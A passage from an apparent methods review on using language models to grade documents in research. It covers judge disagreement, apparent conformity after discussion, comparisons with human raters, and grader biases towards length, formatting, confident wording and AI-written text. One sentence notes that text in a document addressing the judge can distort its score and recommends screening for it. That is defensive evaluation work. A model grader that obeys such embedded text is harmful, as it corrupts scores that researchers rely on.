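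When the documents are alike, differences between judges can account for a larger share of the variance in scores. *CyclicJudge* (2026) had five judges score models' answers to chatbot questions. For the answers from Claude and Gemini, differences between judges contributed slightly more variance than differences between questions. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from several companies scored the same call transcripts, and on average only 34.4% of the variance came from differences between the calls.

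A small percentage of variance can therefore hide a large difference in points, and a study should report both.

### Evidence or conformity?

One way to increase agreement is to let the judges read each other's assessments. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, did this for a final exam at New York University in which an AI system questioned students aloud. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 each graded the transcripts on five criteria, for a total of up to 20 points. Each judge then read the other two judges' scores, reasons and quotations from the transcript, without their names, and could revise its own scores. These were the averages for the 36 students in autumn 2025:

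| | Gemini | GPT-5 | Claude | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 16.3 | 13.7 | 13.0 | 14.3 |
| After discussion | 15.0 | 14.0 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

All three judges gave the same score on 29% of the individual criteria before the discussion and on 74% afterwards. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.52 to 0.86. With 37 students the following spring, it rose from 0.65 to 0.90.

Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge that the judges may simply have moved towards each other's scores, but they think the changes reflect reasoning. The judges cited passages from the transcripts, and the most lenient one moved furthest. One judge lowered a score after another pointed out that the student had never worked through the project's second-order effects, a good reason that a person can check against the transcript.

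Gemini's shift being the largest is much weaker evidence, because conformity would have the same effect. If each judge had moved 44% of the way towards the average of the other two, Gemini would have dropped by 1.3 points, Claude would have risen by 0.9 and GPT-5 by 0.4. The actual changes were 1.3, 0.9 and 0.3. The average of the three judges also stayed at 14.3. Some students' scores may have changed for good reasons, but the class averages closely match what we would see if the judges had simply moved towards each other.

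An alpha of 0.86 after discussion is therefore weak evidence that the scores are right, and a study should report agreement from before the discussion instead. To test for conformity, researchers could show a judge a false score attributed to another judge and measure how much the judge changes its own score. They could also have human raters grade some transcripts without seeing any model's scores. If discussion improves the grades, the judges' revised scores should be closer to the raters' scores than the average of the judges' original scores is.

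The NYU instructor did grade the autumn exams, but not as a blind test. The instructor's scores were initially closest to Gemini's, but the instructor accepted most of the stricter judges' deductions after reading their evidence. Claude and GPT-5 agreed so closely after the discussion that dropping Gemini would have raised alpha for the total score from 0.83 to 0.97. However, choosing judges by agreement would have removed the one whose scores were initially closest to the instructor's.

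Discussion can still help by bringing up something a judge missed. Researchers should keep the original scores and have a person look at documents whose scores differed widely. Ipeirotis and Rizakos instead propose flagging exams on which the judges still disagree after discussion, which would have sent only one of the 37 spring exams to a person. This approach may miss exams on which the judges came to agree on the same mistake during discussion.

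### Agreement on the wrong standard

Even independent judges that apply the same standard can agree on a wrong score if the standard leaves out something important. Alexander took a high-scoring project and planted seven faults in it, one at a time. Only the fault involving simulated data substantially changed the scores, so the judges could agree that a project was excellent despite a fault that should have lowered its score.

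Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and change it when a small edit alters that quality. They also found that a method that uses only surface form could reproduce 55–67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. Judges could therefore agree with each other, and fairly often with people, without assessing the content.

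For the second test, researchers could alter a workplace plan so that a key recommendation contradicts the evidence. If all the judges still give it the original score, their agreement may reflect a shared error.

A shared rubric causes the same problem. In the Polish procurement exam, one judge gave high scores to the failed judgments, and several more judges using the committee's criteria might well have agreed with it.

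### What a second judge can reveal

The best choice of a second judge depends on which error the researcher is looking for.

| Check | Can reveal | Will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Another model from the same company | Misreadings by a weaker model and differences between versions | Habits common to the company's models |
| A model from another company | One company's habits, including a preference for its own models' work | Errors common to most models |
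| An independently written rubric and prompt | Scores that depend on one person's wording or choice of criteria | Errors that models make under any rubric |

Models from the same company don't always agree. In Sunkavalli's audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower (out of 1,000) than Sonnet 4.5, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025) found large differences among older models. On 30 Chinese stories by university students, Gemini 1.5 Pro's weighted kappa with one certified rater was 0.70, while Gemini 2.0's was 0.32. A correlation of 0.92 between two OpenAI models is therefore some evidence that the smaller one wasn't scoring erratically.

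Using a model from another company reduces shared errors in some studies but not in others. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families. Among leading models, Hossain and colleagues found average error correlations of 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different companies. The correlation between leading models and small open models was only 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective size but raised the accuracy of its majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%, because the small models were much less accurate.

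Rewording the rubric is an easy way to test whether the scores depend on its phrasing. When Sunkavalli did this, about 94% of pairs of judges kept the same order of severity on the Portuguese essays, but only 78% did on the English ones. A reworded rubric still contains the same criteria, so a rubric that someone else writes from scratch is a broader test. In PanCanBench, GPT-5's rubrics produced much higher scores than the doctors' did. Comparing judges on a single rubric could not have shown this difference.

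### When to use a panel

Panels don't reliably beat the best single judge. Kohli's panel was 0.2 percentage points more accurate than its best member on one dataset and 6.5 and 2.5 points less accurate on two others. Rao and Callison-Burch found no clear gain from combining their judges. Jiao and colleagues' average of ten models usually agreed less with the raters than the best single model did. In *SynthAVE*, however, the panel outperformed every individual judge.

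But researchers can identify the best judge only by comparing the judges with people or with known answers. Until they have done that, a panel protects them from relying on a particularly bad one. Two judges may be enough. In Lin's experiment, the average reliability was 0.923 for panels of two and 0.922 for the panel of six, and even the worst pair reached 0.869. For memos and plans, where judges probably differ more, two or three judges from different companies seem a sensible start. Researchers should report the judges' scores separately as well as combined, because an average can hide a large difference in severity.

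More complicated ways of combining the votes help very little. Kohli tried methods that give more weight to better judges. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved. Once a study has two or three judges, any further budget is better spent on human raters.

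## Comparison with trained human raters

Human raters can expose an error that all the model judges share, if the comparison is well designed. The researcher has to decide which documents people will grade, who will grade them and what the graders will know.

### Choosing the documents

A random sample can leave out the documents that matter most. In the second task of the Gap experiment, the judge gave 68% of the documents full marks. A random sample of 48 documents would include about 33 with full marks and very few weak ones. A better method is to divide the judge's scores into bands and draw documents at random from each.

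Having people grade only the documents that a judge scored highest and lowest would exaggerate its agreement with human raters. Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.60 with human scores across all the documents. If people grade only the top and bottom tenths by the judge's score, the correlation will rise to about 0.80, assuming normally distributed scores.

Sampling by bands also distorts averages unless the researcher corrects for it. Suppose the judge is 6 points too lenient on the weakest fifth of documents and 1 point too lenient on the rest, so that it is 2 points too lenient on average. If half the sample comes from the weakest fifth, the unadjusted average will be 3.5 points. Weighting each band by its share of all the documents brings the average back to 2 points.

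In an experiment, the sample should also cover every group. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* used 117 replies, about a tenth of the total, and balanced them by task version, education, access to AI and whether the judge's score was above or below the median.

### Trained, expert or both

"Trained" has no fixed meaning, but a useful minimum is that raters have studied the rubric, practised on documents with agreed scores and come close to those scores before they start grading. Training is different from expertise, which means knowing the subject well enough to notice that a claim is wrong or a plan won't work. A well-trained student may apply the rubric consistently to a production plan without noticing that no factory could carry it out, and a supply-chain director who could see the problem may not know what the rubric requires for a 3.

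Farach and colleagues describe their eight raters as trained but don't explain what the training involved or whether the raters knew the clothing business. Studies that do use experts may use very few. Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, a tool that gives writers feedback from a rubric, used two human experts in one check of their judge. With only two, it's hard to tell whether their views are typical of experts.

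### What the raters should not know

Raters should not see the judge's scores, because these will pull their own scores towards them. They also should not know which experimental group a document came from. Removing the group label may not hide this, since people can often recognise AI-written text. In the Argentine experiment, the researchers told the raters that quality would vary a great deal, and that they should not lower a grade because a reply seemed good enough to be AI-generated. Without this instruction, the raters might have marked down the group that used AI, which would have made the judge look too lenient towards that group.

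Layout can also reveal which group a text came from. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that asked writers to specify their goals and break down the task before an AI system drafted a brief. Briefs from this interface had more visible headings than those from the control group. The judge's scores were sensitive to layout, so the researchers removed the formatting before the judge's final grading. The human raters still saw the briefs with their original formatting, so they and the judge graded slightly different versions.

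Raters who work online can paste a document into a chatbot and copy its score. That would turn the human check into another comparison between models, so it's worth having at least some raters work under supervision.

### Two ratings for each document

At least two people should grade each document independently. With only one human rating per document, a low correlation between the human and model scores could be due to poor grading by either the person or the model.

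How researchers pair the raters also matters. At Gap, the eight raters worked in four fixed pairs, and each pair graded its own 24 documents. If one pair gave low scores, its documents may have been worse or the pair may have been stricter. Having all eight raters grade the same five or six documents would have helped separate these explanations.

Like a panel of judges, raters should record their scores before they discuss them.

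### The Gap experiment in full

Farach and colleagues studied how employees could get more out of Microsoft's Copilot. They assigned 388 Gap employees to 194 pairs and put half the pairs in a control group. In the first task, each pair had 30 minutes to write an AI adoption plan. Control pairs worked however they liked. The other pairs had to meet by video, discuss the plan aloud and have Copilot write a draft from the transcript.

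In the second task, everyone worked alone on a response to three concerns about AI: data privacy, job losses and energy use. The control group had first received ordinary training on Copilot's features, while the treatment group had learned to treat it as a "thought partner". The judge used a separate rubric for each task:

| Criterion | Scale | What earned the top score |
|---|---|---|
| **First task: plan** | | |
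| Opportunities | 0–6 | Three opportunities, each with a clear description, a named system or stakeholder, a detailed impact and an assessment of feasibility |
| Risks | 0–6 | Three risks, each with a description, specifics, an impact and a way to test for it |
| Action steps | 1–5 | Ready for an executive, with dates, owners and measures of success |
| Strategic insight | 1–5 | A non-obvious insight with its downstream effects |
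| **Second task: response** | | |
| Understanding of the problem | 1–5 | All three concerns linked to specific Gap operations |
| Internal strategy | 1–5 | Ready for an executive, with audiences, talking points and actions |
| External strategy | 1–5 | A constructive, proactive account |
| Completeness | 1–5 | Fully developed |

GPT-4o-mini graded 887 documents three times each, including drafts saved along the way. The final versions were 164 plans and 210 responses. The three runs' scores differed on 47% of first-task documents, typically by only one point. The researchers calculated the totals themselves because the model's total sometimes didn't match its separate scores.

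The check against GPT-4o also looked reassuring. The two models' scores correlated at 0.92 and differed by 1.81 points on a typical document. GPT-4o-mini was only 0.34 points more lenient on average.

The human raters disagreed with the judge much more about how good the work was:

| | Possible scores | Judge's average | Raters' average | Difference | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | 2–22 | 13.8 | 9.6 | 4.2 | 0.79 |
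| Responses | 4–20 | 17.3 | 11.8 | 5.5 | 0.58 |

Across both tasks, the raters scored 4.9 points lower than the judge. On the responses, the gap was a third of the available range, or about 1.4 levels on every criterion. Neither the repeated runs nor GPT-4o's scores had revealed this difference. GPT-4o was presumably almost as lenient as GPT-4o-mini, since their scores were so close.

The judge was much better at ranking the plans than the responses. Its rank correlations with the raters were between 0.72 and 0.83 on the plans' individual criteria, and about 0.5 on each of the responses' criteria. Tied top scores partly explain the weaker result on the responses, because the judge can't rank the 68% of documents that tie for first place, although the raters evidently saw differences among them.

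Agreement between the raters was also modest, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.47. Farach and colleagues conclude that the rubric was ambiguous, not that the judge had failed. Ambiguity plausibly explains why the raters disagreed with each other, but it doesn't explain the judge's leniency. If two people read "executive-ready" differently, one will score higher than the other, but their average won't usually end up 5 points below the judge's.

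The check was also smaller than planned, because only 61 of the 96 selected documents received both ratings. The missing ones may have been harder to grade. The judge's scores averaged 13.8 points for the plans in the human check and about 13.5 for all the plans, which is somewhat reassuring.

The judge's leniency didn't differ significantly between the experimental groups (*p* = 0.18 for the plans and 0.12 for the responses). But with at most 48 documents per task, the check could easily have missed a difference of 2 points.

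Length may have influenced the judge. Its scores correlated with word count, with a rank correlation of 0.65 for the plans and 0.44 for the responses. Control pairs wrote 740 words on average and the other pairs 454, and adjusting for length cut the estimated effect of the meeting protocol by a third. But longer plans may be better, especially under a rubric that asks for three opportunities and three risks with four details each. The human scores could help settle whether the judge favored length itself, but Farach and colleagues don't report how closely those scores correlated with length.

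### Figures that don't fit together

Some of the agreement statistics from Gap are hard to reconcile. The judge's weighted kappa was −0.40 with the first rater in each pair and −0.21 with the second, which would mean they agreed less than expected by chance. Yet the judge's rank correlations with the raters' average were 0.79 and 0.58.

Leniency can't explain this, because quadratic-weighted kappa always has the same sign as the covariance. If the judge's scores were negatively correlated with both raters' scores, they should also have been negatively correlated with the average of the raters' scores. We estimate that kappa for the plans should have been between 0.45 and 0.65, based on the reported averages and the spread of the judge's scores. A likely explanation is a mistake in the calculation, such as reversing the order of one set of scores.

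It's also unclear whose scores the reported ICC of 0.56 compares. The text mentions it alongside the judge's leniency and gives the raters' 0.47 separately, so the 0.56 seems to describe agreement between the judge and the raters. The figure of 0.61 for the plans alone fits this reading, but the 0.48 for the responses doesn't, because with a 5.5-point difference in averages, a small spread in the judge's scores and a correlation of about 0.58, the ICC for the responses could hardly be above 0.31.

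Confidentiality agreements with Gap prevent the researchers from publishing the scores, so outsiders can't recalculate these figures. The averages and rank correlations are at least consistent with the rest of the paper, and they deserve more weight than the kappas or the ICC.

### The highest correlation a judge could reach

Even a perfect judge won't correlate perfectly with human scores, because human scores contain errors. We can estimate the highest correlation a judge could reach from how well the raters agree with each other.

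An ICC of 0.47 means that 47% of the variance in one rater's scores comes from the documents and 53% from error. Averaging two independent raters halves the error part, to 26.5%. The documents' share of what remains is:

47 ÷ (47 + 26.5) = 0.64

The two raters' average therefore has a reliability of 0.64. A perfect judge would give each document the score that an unlimited number of such raters would give on average. The correlation between that score and the average of two raters is the square root of 0.64, or 0.80. More raters would raise the limit:

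| Raters per document | Reliability of their average | Highest correlation for a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

The judge's correlation of 0.79 on the plans is almost at the limit for two raters, but this doesn't mean that its ranking was nearly perfect, because the limit is uncertain. The raters' agreement of 0.47 combines both tasks, and they may have agreed better on the plans. With 61 documents, the true agreement could also be from about 0.25 to 0.65, which would put the limit between 0.63 and 0.89.

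Tied scores further limit the correlation for the responses. If 68% of documents tie for the top score, the judge's rank correlation with true quality can't exceed 0.83, even if it ranks the rest perfectly. Multiplying this by 0.80, the limit set by the raters' errors, gives about 0.66, so the observed 0.58 is closer to the maximum than it looks. But the ties, unlike the raters' errors, are a fault in the judge's grading, because it scored too leniently.

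A judge can also exceed the limit because it shares the raters' biases. The calculation assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the raters' errors. If the judge and the raters all overrate long or fluent documents, they will agree more closely without grading any better.

### A much closer match in Argentina

In the Argentine experiment, GPT-5-mini graded each reply to the fictional boss ten times, and the researchers averaged the scores. For 83% of replies, the highest and lowest scores were less than 1.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. Scores from any two runs correlated at 0.98 or slightly higher.

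Two economics students, an undergraduate and a master's student, then independently graded the 117 sampled replies using the same detailed rubrics as the judge. They didn't know the purpose of the experiment. The judge's scores correlated at 0.92 with one student's and at 0.95 with both the other's and the students' average. Most replies on a plot of the scores are close to the line of exact agreement between the judge and the students, so the judge doesn't seem to have had a severity problem like the one at Gap.

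The paper doesn't report how well the students agreed with each other, but we can work it out from these three correlations. If the students used a similar spread of scores, their scores must have correlated at about 0.93. The judge therefore agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other.

The team also hired an outside researcher to grade the replies again. This researcher had the criteria from the study's registration and the task materials, but not the team's detailed rubrics, and didn't know which participants had used AI. The three regradings all used language models:

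- In the first, GPT-5.1 Pro turned the criteria into a full rubric, and another version of GPT-5.1 applied it.
- The second added a fact sheet about each version of the task.
- In the third, the model ranked replies in groups of ten, and a program converted the rankings to Elo ratings, the system used for chess players.

| Regrading | Correlation with the original scores | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
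| Model-written rubric | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Same rubric with fact sheets | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Rankings converted to Elo ratings | 0.78 | 0.93 |

The Elo ratings put the replies in nearly the same order. Their ordinary correlation is lower mainly because Elo ratings have no maximum or minimum, so very good and very bad replies are further apart than on a 10-point scale.

The team also tried single runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3.0. The estimated benefit of AI was somewhat larger with Claude and smaller with Gemini, but the estimate of how far AI narrowed the gap between education groups barely changed.

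These regradings show that the scores don't depend much on one prompt or rubric. They can't rule out a mistake that language models share, so the students' grades are the most valuable check. But the students and the judge used the same rubric with the same examples, so their agreement shows that they applied the rubric in the same way but doesn't show that it rewards the right things.

### Why the results were so different

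The choice of judge could be one reason for the difference, since GPT-5-mini is newer and better than GPT-4o-mini. But the human raters at Gap also agreed much less with each other than the Argentine students did, and a better judge wouldn't have changed that.

Kewenig and colleagues' study is a useful test because it used a strong model to grade open-ended documents. With AI assistance, 297 people each wrote two briefs, one on a four-day week for city employees and one on hybrid work for a consulting client. GPT-5.4, with high reasoning effort, scored each brief five times on seven criteria, from 1 to 4. The prompt included ten human-scored briefs as examples. Pairs of online raters had graded those ten and another 107 used as test briefs. On the test briefs, the model's scores correlated at only 0.66 with the raters' average, and the ICC was 0.46.

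| | Gap | Argentina | Kewenig and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Plans and responses | Replies diagnosing a problem | Policy and consulting briefs |
| Known correct answer | No | Yes, for the diagnosis | No |
| Writers with AI | All | About half | All |
| Judge | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.4 |
| Correlation with the raters' average | 0.79 and 0.58 (ranks) | 0.95 | 0.66 |

So a better model and human-scored examples were not enough to produce close agreement. Rubric detail doesn't seem to be the main explanation either. The Argentine team's rubrics had an example for every score level, while Gap's had short descriptions. But the outside researcher in Argentina got nearly the same scores with a model-written replacement for the team's rubrics, though it was also detailed.

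The task probably matters most. The Argentine replies concerned a problem with a definite cause, and the report that participants had read contained the evidence for it. A grader could check whether a reply identified that cause, but has no comparable way to check for "strategic insight".

The wide range in quality probably helped as well. About half of the Argentine participants had no AI assistant, so the replies ranged from confused notes to polished analyses. In the other two studies, everyone had AI help, which tends to make documents more alike and therefore harder to rank. This explanation fits the Gap responses better than the plans, because the judge's scores for the plans varied widely.

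The Argentine team could use its existing data to test the effect of spread in the scores by calculating the correlation separately for participants with and without AI. If the correlation fell well below 0.95 in both groups, much of the close match would come from the difference between the groups.

The raters are the hardest factor to assess. Two students graded everything in Argentina, while four separate pairs divided the work at Gap, where differences in severity between pairs could have affected the results. Having the same two people grade a sample from both studies would show how much of the difference comes from the raters.

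### Giving people and the judge the same examples

Training a model judge and human raters on the same documents is one way to bring the judge's scale closer to theirs. Contractor and Reyes (2026) did this in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. In their experiment, 211 US undergraduates studied blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing, some with AI. The students wrote an essay on their topic, then another a week later without AI.

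The researchers recruited 309 online graders with a master's degree or a doctorate, and excluded 23 who failed a comprehension check. Each grader first read two sample essays with suggested scores and the reasons for them. Three or four graders, who didn't know which students had been allowed to use AI, then scored each essay from 0 to 10 for overall quality and on five criteria. Claude Fable 5.1 received the same two essays, scores and reasons, and gave each score in a separate request.

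Shared examples should reduce differences in severity, because a person and a model can both see what a 7 looks like. But they also make the two sets of scores less independent. If the researchers scored a sample essay too generously, people and Claude may both copy the mistake, and comparing their scores won't reveal it. The examples also covered only part of the scale. The weaker essay had scores of 4 to 8, so there was no example of a 2.

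The graders also had a financial reason to agree with one another. Each was paid $15 and had a better chance of winning another $10 if their scores resembled those of other people grading the same essay. This discourages careless scoring, but it also rewards graders for guessing the usual score instead of giving an unusual but correct one. It would be safer to reward graders for scoring close to experts on a few hidden test essays.

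For their main results, Contractor and Reyes averaged the human graders' mean with Claude's score, so Claude's score counted as much as those of the three or four human graders combined. They also ran the analysis with each set of scores alone, which is essential with this method.

Simple mistakes can also make human ratings unreliable. The researchers had to discard the ratings for three essays because the graders had received the wrong essay question. A grader who sees the wrong question may give a good essay a low score for relevance, and the resulting disagreement would look like an error by the judge.

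### Are people the right standard?

Whether human scores are the right standard for a model judge depends on what the judge is for. If a school wants a judge to give the marks its teachers would give, the teachers' marks are the right standard by definition. But for an experimenter who wants to know whether a plan is good, human scores are only evidence, and sometimes weak evidence. In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, human graders gave higher marks to consultants with AI even when those consultants had recommended the wrong brand. Contractor and Reyes used Claude to grade partly because their human graders might not know enough about the technical subjects.

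There is still a strong case for beginning with human raters, because people are the intended readers of a plan or memo and can know things that the document and the rubric leave out. It makes sense to choose raters who would use such a document at work, at least for criteria such as feasibility. Trained raters without that experience can check whether a plan names owners and dates.

When human raters and a model judge disagree, someone has to reread the documents. At Gap, the human scores seem more believable, because the responses came at the end of a full day of training and it's unlikely that more than two thirds of them were fully developed and ready for an executive. But the raters may have been too harsh, and the averages don't show how much of the difference comes from them and how much from the judge.

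The briefs in Kewenig and colleagues' study are a harder case. On the same 107 briefs, the raters found an average benefit from the new interface of about 0.44 points on the 4-point scale in the first task, while the judge's estimate was 0.07. They differed most on feasibility, where the raters scored briefs from the new interface 1.2 points higher and the judge's scores showed no difference. Kewenig and colleagues reasonably conclude that the judge didn't exaggerate the benefit. But it may have missed most of a real improvement, or the raters may have been impressed by headings that weren't shown to the judge.

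To find out, the researchers could give new raters the plain text that the judge received. If the feasibility advantage disappeared, layout would be the likely cause. If it remained, someone who has managed such projects could read the dozen briefs with the largest disagreements, along with the reasons for both scores, without knowing which score came from the model. For plans that a company adopts, the researchers could also check six months later which steps people carried out and whether they worked, a test that doesn't depend on raters or judges.

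## Systematic biases of model graders

A grader is biased when something outside the rubric, such as a document's length or layout, consistently raises or lowers its scores. Repeated grading and panels of judges may not reveal such a bias.

A correlation between scores and a feature doesn't prove bias. At Gap, longer plans scored higher, but they may also have been better. To find out, researchers can change the feature, keep the content and have the judge grade both versions. In a padding test, they add text that contributes nothing. In a rewriting test, they change the wording but keep the facts and arguments. The estimate of the bias is:

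bias = average of (score of the altered document − score of the original)

Comparing each document with an altered version of itself cancels out differences in quality between documents, but it is hard to change only one thing. Padding can make a document harder to read, so the padded version may deserve a lower score. A model that rewrites a document may also correct an error or drop a qualification, so someone has to check the new versions before the judge grades them.

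### Length

*Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) tested how padding affected the scores of 545 short answers from a test of students' personal and professional skills. In one question, two friends leading a group project clash over a strict schedule, and students explain how the friends could have worked together better. GPT-5 models looked for relevant features in each answer, and a regression turned these into a score from 1 to 5.

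| Added text | Average length in words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 |
| A sentence naming the skill being tested | 62 | 3.09 |
| A summary of the scenario | 96 | 3.12 |
| A stock phrase about being respectful and non-judgmental | 66 | 3.28 |
| A second copy of the answer | 107 | 2.82 |

Length alone did not raise scores. Walsh and Ivan contrast this with an older kind of automatic scorer, which raised scores by 0.93 points on a 1-to-6 scale when essays repeated their own text. The stock phrase raised scores slightly, perhaps because it is relevant to the skills being tested.

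Walsh and Ivan also checked that their grader responded to content, since a grader that ignored the answers would pass a padding test too. When they paired answers with the wrong question, the average score fell to 2.38 if the question tested the same skill and to 1.69 if it tested a different skill. Both researchers work for the company that runs the exam. Their system also learned its weights from human scores, so a model that scores documents directly might do worse.

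Lin's results show that a correlation between length and score need not mean that judges favour length. Within each exam question, longer answers scored higher, with a typical rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 for every judge. But Claude Sonnet 5's answers were more than twice as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's, at about 520 characters compared with 230, and their average scores were almost equal, at 87.5% and 86.8% of full marks. Lin's explanation for the correlation is that an answer covering more of the rubric is both longer and better. The near-equal averages are good evidence against a large length bias under a detailed rubric, but they don't show whether padding an answer would raise its score. If Sonnet's answers were slightly weaker, a small bonus for length could have hidden the difference.

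Judges that choose between two answers are less consistent in how they treat length. Soumik, in *Judging the Judges*, measured their preference for an expanded version of an answer over a shorter one, with 0 meaning no preference. Llama and two Gemini models favoured the longer version (0.24 to 0.44), GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one (−0.12). All of them usually recognised truncated answers as incomplete.

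People may reward length more than models do. In Kucia and colleagues' study, essay length correlated at 0.71 with human scores and at only 0.39 with a model's. They interpret this as the model following the rubric more strictly. Other possible explanations are that the model missed some of what made the longer essays better, or that its scores were noisier, which would weaken any correlation. For scientific papers, however, *MMReview* (2025) found that models' scores rose with length in a way that human reviewers' scores did not.

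A rubric that specifies exactly what earns points seems to be the best protection. Soumik also tested nine strategies aimed at several biases at once. The largest gains in agreement were 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini Pro were smaller and not significant. Since judges differ so much, researchers should test how their judge scores padded versions of their own documents, for example a report with its summary repeated at the end.

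### Polish and formatting

Polish also had little effect on the scores from Walsh and Ivan's system. After a program randomly changed 30% of the characters in each answer, which made the text barely legible, the average score fell only from 3.11 to 2.98. With 40% changed, it fell to 2.24. Rewriting the answers in much simpler English, about six school grades lower, reduced the average score by 0.11 points. The system was meant to give little weight to polish, because the test isn't supposed to measure writing.

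In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran a larger rewriting test on 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a major AI conference. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper twice, once in the style of a native English speaker and once in the style of a non-native speaker, without adding grammatical mistakes. Six models reviewed each version separately and scored it from 1 to 10. The native-style versions drew more praise for presentation, but none of the models gave them significantly higher scores.

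To check that the test could detect a bias, Macharla Vasu and colleagues told three of the models to put substantial weight on style and presentation. The native-style version then won 2.2 to 6.8 times as often as the other. A general phrase about presentation in a rubric could therefore affect the whole score. Giving writing quality its own criterion with a fixed number of points is safer.

Formatting seems to matter more than wording. In Soumik's comparisons, style preferences ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 across judges and mostly favoured text with headings, bullet points and similar formatting over plain prose. These results come from choices between two answers, so they may overstate the effect on a document graded alone. The simplest remedy is to give the judge plain text, as Kewenig and colleagues did after finding that layout affected their judge's scores. Text in a document that addresses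 the judge can also distort its score, so researchers should screen for it before grading.

### Confident wording

The same experiment did find a bias towards confident writing. Claude Opus 5 wrote two more versions of each paper, one confident and one full of cautious phrases such as "appears to" and "may suggest". The table shows how often each version got the higher score, and how often a paper passed the acceptance threshold in only one version.

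| Judge | Confident version higher | Cautious version higher | Only confident version accepted | Only cautious version accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

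Some of these changes are due to chance, so the difference between the last two columns is a better estimate of the bias. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, that difference is 18 percentage points.

The models seem to penalise caution more than they reward confidence. All six models scored the cautious versions significantly below the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above them. The cautious versions also differed more from the originals in hedging, with 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions.

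Some of this may not be bias. Macharla Vasu and colleagues told the rewriting model to preserve each claim's scope and evidence, and automatic checks suggested that it mostly did. But a reader could reasonably think the claims are weaker in a paper with nine times as many hedges. In a memo, "this may cut delays" is a weaker prediction than "this will cut delays", and it may be more honest.

A model grader can agree closely with people and still favour confident writing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the conference's human reviewers slightly better than they matched each other (0.88 compared with 0.84), yet it favoured the confident version by the widest ratio of the six. Changing the reviewing instructions didn't remove the effect. A rubric could award points for stating uncertainty accurately, but that remedy still needs testing.

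### AI-written text

A model judge's preference for AI-written text can distort the results of an experiment in which only one group has AI help. Suppose a judge adds 1 point to any document with AI-like wording. If 80% of the AI group's documents have such wording and 10% of the control group's do, the judge will overstate the benefit of AI by 0.7 points. If both groups use AI equally, the error cancels out. This bias is broader than a judge's preference for text from its own company's models, so using judges from several companies may not remove it.

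There is some evidence that model graders prefer AI-written text. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a model judge and human raters scored stories on 11 aspects of creativity without knowing who had written them. Unlike the human raters, the judge strongly favoured the AI-written stories. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites a similar finding for essays.

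Such comparisons can't show whether the judge is responding to wording or to content, but *LLM-REVal* (2025) partly separates the two. Its model reviewers preferred AI-written research papers to longer, human-written ones. When a model polished the human papers paragraph by paragraph, changing the phrasing but not the content, the papers' scores rose. Wording therefore explains at least part of the preference. But polishing may also have made the papers clearer, which would justify a higher score under many rubrics.

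Not every study suggests that models favour AI text. In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, access to GPT-4 raised the grades given by humans more than those given by GPT-4, the opposite of what a strong preference would produce. Human raters can also be biased against AI. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, cite a study in which people evaluating applications to a non-profit organisation marked down cover letters that seemed to come from ChatGPT. If a model scores AI-assisted work higher than people do, the error could therefore be in either set of scores.

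To check whether wording contributes to a gap in grades between two groups of documents, researchers can have the same model polish every document from both groups, and then grade the original and polished versions. If the gap shrinks, some of it came from wording. Researchers could use the polished versions for criteria about content and the originals for criteria about writing. Polishing could also blur real differences in content, so a person should compare a sample of the originals with their polished versions.

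### Leniency at the top of the scale

The many full marks at Gap are an example of this leniency. Researchers can test for it by comparing how often the judge and the raters give the top score, or by having the judge grade documents with known faults.

Leniency depends heavily on the model. In Macharla Vasu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 gave the native-style papers an average of 3.6 out of 10, while Qwen3 VL gave the same papers 8.0. The acceptance threshold was 4.5, so Qwen would have accepted almost all of them, although the conference had rejected half. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, the judge gave every AI-written story the same score on some aspects of creativity, even though the stories came from different models.

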